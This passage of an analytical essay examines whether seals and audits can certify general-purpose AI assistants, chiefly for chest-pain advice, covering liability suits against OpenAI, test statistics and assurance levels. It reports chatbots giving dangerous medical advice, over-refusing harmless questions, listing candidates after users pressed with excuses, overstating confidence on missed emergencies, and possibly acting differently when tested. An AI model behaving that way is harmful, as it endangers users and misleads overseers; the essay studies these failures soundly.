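A certificate does not excuse the maker from liability. A court may consider whether the product met the relevant safety requirements, but it may still find the product defective. The maker is not liable if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but this exception will seldom help a company that chose a voluntary seal. Makers also cannot use their terms of service to avoid liability.

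Several rules make it easier to prove a case about a complex product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In the example, these rules should raise *p*. Regulation and liability would then reinforce each other, since breaking a regulation makes liability easier to prove.

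The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses their savings through bad pension advice would need another legal basis for a claim.

The other limit comes from the difference between a product and the information in it. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble similarly excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.

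A developer could argue that a reply about chest pain is also information. The better answer is probably that the assistant is software that works by producing such replies, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

### Is an assistant's answer a product?

American courts face a similar question, because strict liability generally applies to products and not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart as a technical tool, much like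 a compass.

An assistant writes prose, as the encyclopedia's author did, but people also use it as a tool that turns their symptoms into a recommendation. The developer also differs from Putnam because it built the system that writes the reply, while Putnam published somebody else's text.

The leading chatbot case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by Bosman, Park and colleagues, highlights this distinction. Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as explicitly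 rejecting the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* interprets it as leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

The distinction in *Garcia* is easier to apply to some harms than to others. Remembering a user's secrets and always agreeing with him are design features, but a single wrong sentence about reflux looks more like an "expression". The family of the man with chest pain would therefore do better to argue that the developer had built an assistant that reassures people too readily, and to cite many similar replies as evidence. A certifier's test results could strengthen or weaken that argument.

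### Where the suits against OpenAI stand

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son, Adam, plan his suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI replied in part that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (ThePrint).

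On February 3, 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others to be handled together and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Matthew Raine had opposed this, and OpenAI had supported it, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still described whether it is one as a central question in the litigation. The Raines have not yet had a trial.

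In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death case against OpenAI outside that group, because the state proceedings would not settle all the claims in the case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Courts may therefore disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Most of these suits concern suicide or delusions, but a few concern the kind of advice a doctor might give. In May 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old student sued over his fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach" (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). Another couple sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly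 Tied To ChatGPT*).

The closest case to the chest-pain example is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Unlike many victims of bad advice, he survived and can describe what he read and why he waited. He will still have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time. The courts have not tested his allegations.

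OpenAI is also defending three suits in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT cannot be a product. The first argument is stronger for dual-use answers than for medical advice, because a poisoner who used a reply about cleaning products would be a third party whose crime caused the harm, while no third party is involved when a man follows the assistant's advice about his own chest symptoms.

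On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also object to OpenAI's presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A deception claim depends on what the company told the public, so the states can pursue it even if ChatGPT turns out to be a service rather than a product.

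A seal could weaken or strengthen a state's case that a developer made misleading claims. A developer with a good independent test of its medical advice would have some basis for calling that advice reliable. But if a developer displayed a seal for sound management, or for tests on biological weapons, beside an answer about chest pain, the states might cite it as another misleading claim.

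## Can a seal cover a model whose uses are not fixed in advance?

There are good reasons to doubt that a certifier can test an assistant's advice on medicine and every other subject, though such testing could help its developer answer a charge of misleading the public. UL's mark depends on known hazards, repeatable tests and products that stay the same after testing. A general-purpose assistant has no defined use, so a tester has no obvious place to start or stop. Its developer can change the model, its instructions or its sources of information at any time, and nobody has a complete list of the ways its answers can hurt someone.

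Hazards can be hard for engineers to predict even within one subject. Ashwin Ramaswamy's team tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a crisis banner to people who wrote about suicide. In one scenario, where the patient had already identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also gave laboratory results and vital signs, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

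### How much can clean tests prove?

Suppose a certifier asks an assistant *n* questions and finds no bad answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

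| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2% | 200,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

After 5,000 tests without a bad answer, the assistant could still give 6,000 bad answers in 10 million conversations. The true number may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. A certifier would need about 3 million clean tests to show a failure rate below one in a million.

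Somebody would also have to mark the answers. At two minutes each, marking 3 million answers would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 doctors working full-time for a year. Language models can mark faster, but their marks differ from people's. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a paper on emergency triage tools, GPT-5.2 was stricter overall than clinicians. Its agreement with lay people's ratings stayed weak even when it had clinicians' answers for comparison. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models as markers, which disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages. At that rate, doctors would have to settle about 345,000 disagreements in a set of 3 million answers.

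The tests also have to be independent, and they often are not. In 128 conversations about textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department. If these were 128 independent tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3%. But they were versions of only four medical scenarios that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. If all the versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, Ramaswamy's team had something closer to four tests, and four successes only rule out failure rates above 53%.

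But one in a million is too strict a target for most advice, because people accept higher error rates from doctors. In a study published in 2000, J. Hector Pope and colleagues found that American emergency departments had mistakenly sent home 19 of 889 patients who were having heart attacks, or 2.1%. If an assistant caught every heart attack in about 150 varied, realistic cases, a certifier could show that it misses a smaller share than that. This standard would be demanding, because an emergency department can run a heart tracing and blood tests, while an assistant has only the man's description. Testing for 20 other dangerous conditions in the same way would bring the total to only a few thousand cases.

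The arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to a seal that promises no rare catastrophes, but a much weaker objection to one for advice on chest pain. For chest pain, the greater difficulty is making the test cases realistic.

### Do tests resemble real conversations?

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the test questions resemble what people actually ask. The randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford is good evidence that they may not, since participants using language models did far worse than the models alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that these participants did no better than a control group without AI. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. A certifier that tested only the models would have given its seal to products that brought the participants no measurable benefit.

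Newer models have more medical knowledge, but their first replies can still be poor when a patient is vague. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* presents four cases, written by the researchers, in which the patient opens with a short, misspelled message and the danger emerges later. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on these cases in July 2026. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

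Chest pain was the exception. When the patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models began with warnings about emergencies and asked questions. Another patient, a 60-year-old man with acute pain in the upper abdomen, which can come from the heart, wrote only that his stomach hurt and he felt sick. Two of the three models began with self-care, and one suggested a heating pad and ginger tea. A man with a tight feeling since dinner could easily call it indigestion, so an assistant might pass every test that contains the word "chest" and still give him bad advice.

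That study is small, with one run per model for each case. The models corrected a patient's dangerous plan in eight of nine conversations once he stated it. The most useful lesson for a certifier is that the opening message matters. Testers could collect openings from real patients instead of writing their own when they already know the diagnosis.

The tests of ChatGPT Health have a similar problem with the form of the reply, because the researchers' message told the product to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy's team ran the tests on January 9–11, 2026, when the product used a version of GPT-5 mini. With replies in this form, the results for chest pain were reassuring. None of the 32 replies about new chest pain during exertion advised slower care than the physicians wanted, and all 32 replies about sudden, tearing chest pain sent the patient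 to the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in some tests let every model answer freely. In 60% of the free-text replies, the advice on getting urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood-sugar reading. In 37%, the model asked the patient a question. A tester who marks only the first reply is therefore judging the conversation before it is finished. The team recommends scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions and each is tested on the same patient. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

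The version tested sometimes differs from the one people use. In November, the American broadcaster NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which reported on a study of seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of her report, *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three.

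Anthropic, Claude's developer, replied that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the connection software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit behind the study said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the published figures. A certifier could avoid it by testing the consumer product, though that is slower, and the developer might have to permit large-scale automated tests.

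NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, which sometimes included the excuse that the user was in a hurry. A certifier that asked each question once would have passed all five.

Scoring rules can change the reported error rate too. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reported that 29% of answers to general election questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Excluding answers that were only incomplete or unclear lowers the figure to 12%, close to the rate that NPR reported. A certifier that set a limit of 20% could pass or fail the same answers, depending on whether it counted omissions.

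### The trade-off behind a refusal

More realistic tests would not solve the dual-use problem with the question about cleaning products. A tester who sees only the question and the reply cannot always tell whether the reply was right, because that depends on who asked. An assistant that refuses more often helps fewer people who mean harm, but it also withholds advice from people who need it.

To compare a cautious version of an assistant with an open one, suppose the assistant receives a million questions a month about household chemicals, 100 of them from people who mean harm. These figures are invented.

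| | Cautious version | Open version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 60% |
| Innocent questions answered | 90% | 99% |
| Average of those two rates | 92.5% | 79.5% |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 90% | 99% |

A certifier would rank the cautious version higher by averaging the two rates, but the open version higher by counting every request equally. The cautious version stops 35 more harmful answers a month than the open one and leaves about 90,000 more innocent questions unanswered. It is the worse choice for questions about bleach, since the warning is already on the bottle, but would be the better choice for questions about a nerve agent. Because a single pass mark hides this trade-off, a certifier should at least publish both rates, separately for mild and grave dangers, so that others can argue about the balance.

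Researchers have measured this trade-off. Paul Röttger and colleagues reported in 2023 that Meta's Llama 2 refused outright to answer 38% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. In a 2024 comparison by Justin Cui and colleagues, models that refused a larger share of harmful requests generally also refused a larger share of harmless ones.

Developers have since tried to reduce the conflict. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI described training a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of either helping fully or refusing. The assistant can tell anyone which cleaning products not to mix without explaining how to produce more of the gas. However, some requests have no part that is both useful and safe.

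Chest-pain advice involves a similar choice, even though nobody means harm. In its 64 replies to clear-cut heart scenarios, ChatGPT Health never advised slower care than the physicians wanted, but 22 times it advised faster care than they thought necessary.

### Seals that promise less

A certifier can avoid some of these problems by claiming less. The narrowest seal covers only the company's process, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. From such a seal, the man with chest pain could learn that the company has a way to notice mistakes, but not how often the assistant makes them.

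*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that checks results as well as process. Assessors interview everyone from a company's leaders to the people its system affects, then grade each stage of the work against written descriptions of good practice. Kim and colleagues tried this on a tool that tags business documents and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing. Each tool had a specific purpose, so the assessors could ask how well it served that purpose. With a general-purpose assistant, they would have to choose which of its many uses to examine.

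A certifier could also certify one use at a time. CDT similarly distinguishes audits of particular uses from certification of models against specific claims. The certifier might examine only advice to adults in the United States who describe possible heart symptoms in English. It could hire actors to play these users, give some the symptoms of a heart attack and others those of reflux, and have each begin with a vague message. The test would be hard to write, but the certifier would know what a good result looks like.

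Such a seal would have awkward limits. After reading the reply, the man might ask whether he can take another blood-pressure tablet or drive himself to hospital, and the certifier may have tested neither question. If the developer offered the certified advice only in a separate health section, most users might never go there, as OpenAI found with its trial. The FDA could also see seeking a certificate for heart symptoms as a statement of intended use. A developer might reasonably accept that in return for a large hospital contract, but it has less reason to accept it for people who pay nothing.

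Certifying a specific claim avoids having to draw a border around a whole use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how an outsider can review a safety claim by examining the evidence, the unstated assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. It warns reviewers to look out for companies that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum has extreme risks in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but the method would work for a claim like this:

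> In March 2027, the free English version of this assistant told at least 98% of simulated patients with heart attacks to seek emergency care, and told no more than 30% of those with harmless chest pain to do so.

A second certifier could repeat the tests and prove the claim wrong. The claim is dated, names a version and includes both kinds of mistake. It also says that the patients were actors or scripts, so a reader knows how far to trust it.

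But if developers choose the claims, they will choose ones they expect to meet. A developer with poor results on chest pain could seek a seal for advice on sleep instead, and few users would notice that the seal didn't cover chest pain. A certifier could prevent this by publishing the same list of claims for every assistant and leaving a blank wherever a developer had declined the test. The list would still omit hazards nobody had thought of, so the certifier would have to add to it as people reported new kinds of harm.

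### How deeply to check, and for how long

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. They intended the levels for whole companies, but the risks they want auditors to cover include unreliable answers that harm users. The table applies the levels to advice on chest pain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What an auditor could establish | What could still escape notice |
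| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | How the submitted versions answer the auditor's own cases | Differences between what the company wrote down and what it does |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Whether the company ran its medical tests as it described, and whether users get the model that the auditor tested | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, and determined fraud |
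| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether later changes have made the advice worse | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company is hiding relevant systems | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at the lowest level and might reach the second by the middle of the year. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible with existing methods.

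A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how good the advice is. An auditor working at level 4 could be very sure that an assistant handles chest pain badly. Anyone who saw "Level 4" beside a chat box would probably think its advice was good, so the levels suit insurers and regulators better than patients.

Part of the cost of the higher levels also goes toward protection against deceit by the company. That protection matters a great deal if the worry is a secret model with its safeguards removed, but less for chest-pain advice, because anyone can test the public product. For that kind of advice, the auditor would probably do more good by spending an extra million dollars on actors, doctors and realistic conversations. The level 2 check that users get the tested model would still be worth having, and it might have prevented some of the argument over Claude's election answers.

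Any of these marks can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, and automatically lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

A certifier would also need to watch the information sources and instructions a model is given. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was now drawing on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A test from early October would therefore have covered a somewhat different product from the one voters used on Election Day. Small changes to a model's instructions can matter just as much. In the July tests with vague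 patients, the researchers also ran every case with a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first. With the same models, the number of first replies that began with self-care advice fell from nine of 12 to none.

But if every such change cancelled the mark, the mark would hardly ever be valid. A developer might also put off a useful improvement to keep its certificate, much as the maker of Prof. Valmed has a reason to keep an older model. A certifier might do better to rerun a secret set of chest-pain cases after each change and suspend the mark if the results got clearly worse. It would need roughly 1,100 cases before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed emergencies from 2% to 4%. It could probably use fewer if it ran the same cases both times, as long as the developer never saw them.

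AIUC-1's quarterly retests help, but a developer can change an assistant several times in a quarter. Rerunning the tests automatically after each change would cost little once the test cases existed. The main expense would be paying doctors to read the answers whenever automatic marking showed a decline.

### Reading real conversations

Reading a random sample of actual conversations avoids the risk that test questions are unrealistic. If doctors read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about chest pain and found ten with dangerous advice, the true rate would probably be between 0.05% and 0.18%. They would also see how people describe their symptoms, which would help them write better cases for the next test before release.

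The developer holds these conversations, and they are private. Before sharing them, it would have to remove names and other identifying details and obtain consent or have some other legal basis. It would also have to let the certifier draw the sample, because otherwise nobody outside could tell whether the developer had left out the worst answers.

Reviewing a smaller sample of doubtful conversations would be cheaper, but the assistant's own confidence ratings may not identify them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) describes a test in which the chatbots also rated their confidence. Almost 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underestimated. Doctors who read only the low-confidence answers would have missed all 23 mistakes.

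Rare subjects need another method. Anthropic told NPR that in one week of September, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations. A certifier that wanted 10,000 such conversations would have to search about 100 million. Software can sort conversations by subject, but it may miss people who describe a heart attack as indigestion, so the certifier would also have to check a sample of the conversations the software put under other subjects.

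Even a perfect sample of conversations leaves out what happened to the users afterward. A doctor reviewing one can see that the assistant told a man to wait, but not whether he then had a heart attack. Developers could ask users the next day how they were, but those who had died or were in intensive care would not answer, so the survey would make the advice look safer than it was.

### What people see in a badge

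A carefully worded claim is not much use if people read it as a general promise. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI. The labels made people more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy but did less to ease worries about the AI's performance.

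A badge might therefore have its greatest effect on someone with chest pain, whatever the certifier had tested. This would be helpful if the certifier had tested the medical advice well, but dangerous if the badge covered only data protection. However, the participants were judging described situations, not deciding whether to call an ambulance.

People start with some distrust of AI advice, which a seal could reduce. In a 2024 study, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Those who believed AI had been involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. Such distrust could kill someone who ignores correct advice to go to hospital, or save someone who ignores mistaken advice to wait until morning. A seal therefore helps only if it makes people trust good advice more than bad advice,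 which a badge that looks the same beside every reply cannot do.

Labelling only some replies can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Some readers apparently assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines too. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified.

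If an assistant labels its tax answers "not tested", its unlabelled medical answers might look approved. Showing the status of every reply would be safer, for example "tested for heart symptoms in March" or "nobody has tested this kind of advice". A certifier could cheaply test whether people understand such labels by showing volunteers the same reply about chest pain with no badge, a general badge or a narrow, dated one, and asking what they would do next.

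### Agencies have the same problem

The 3/*n* bound also applies to public agencies. If the FDA tested an assistant with 5,000 questions and found no errors, it would know no more about rare failures than a private certifier with the same results. It would also have to choose the questions, decide how to grade the answers and consider whether the results still held after the next update.

Agencies that regulate medicines have long faced this problem. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. About 10,000 babies had received it in trials, too few to establish a rare risk. By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage after vaccination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.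 Scientists later estimated the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 babies. The makers of two replacement vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 babies.

The trials before approval had not settled the question, but public agencies were collecting reports and acted within a year. A certifier that learned of a similar pattern could withdraw its seal, but the assistant would stay on sale. An agency with the right powers can demand the developer's records, order a correction for every user and require the next developer to run a larger test.

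This worked for the vaccine because doctors knew which babies had received it and recognised the blockage as unusual. Heart attacks are common, and a hospital seldom has reason to ask whether the patient consulted an assistant first. An agency could ask some emergency departments to put that question to every patient who arrives late with a heart attack, and could require developers to supply the conversation if the patient agrees. A few hundred such records could show a regulator that one assistant repeatedly told people with the same symptoms to wait, though they would not give a failure rate, because nobody would know how many people had received good advice.
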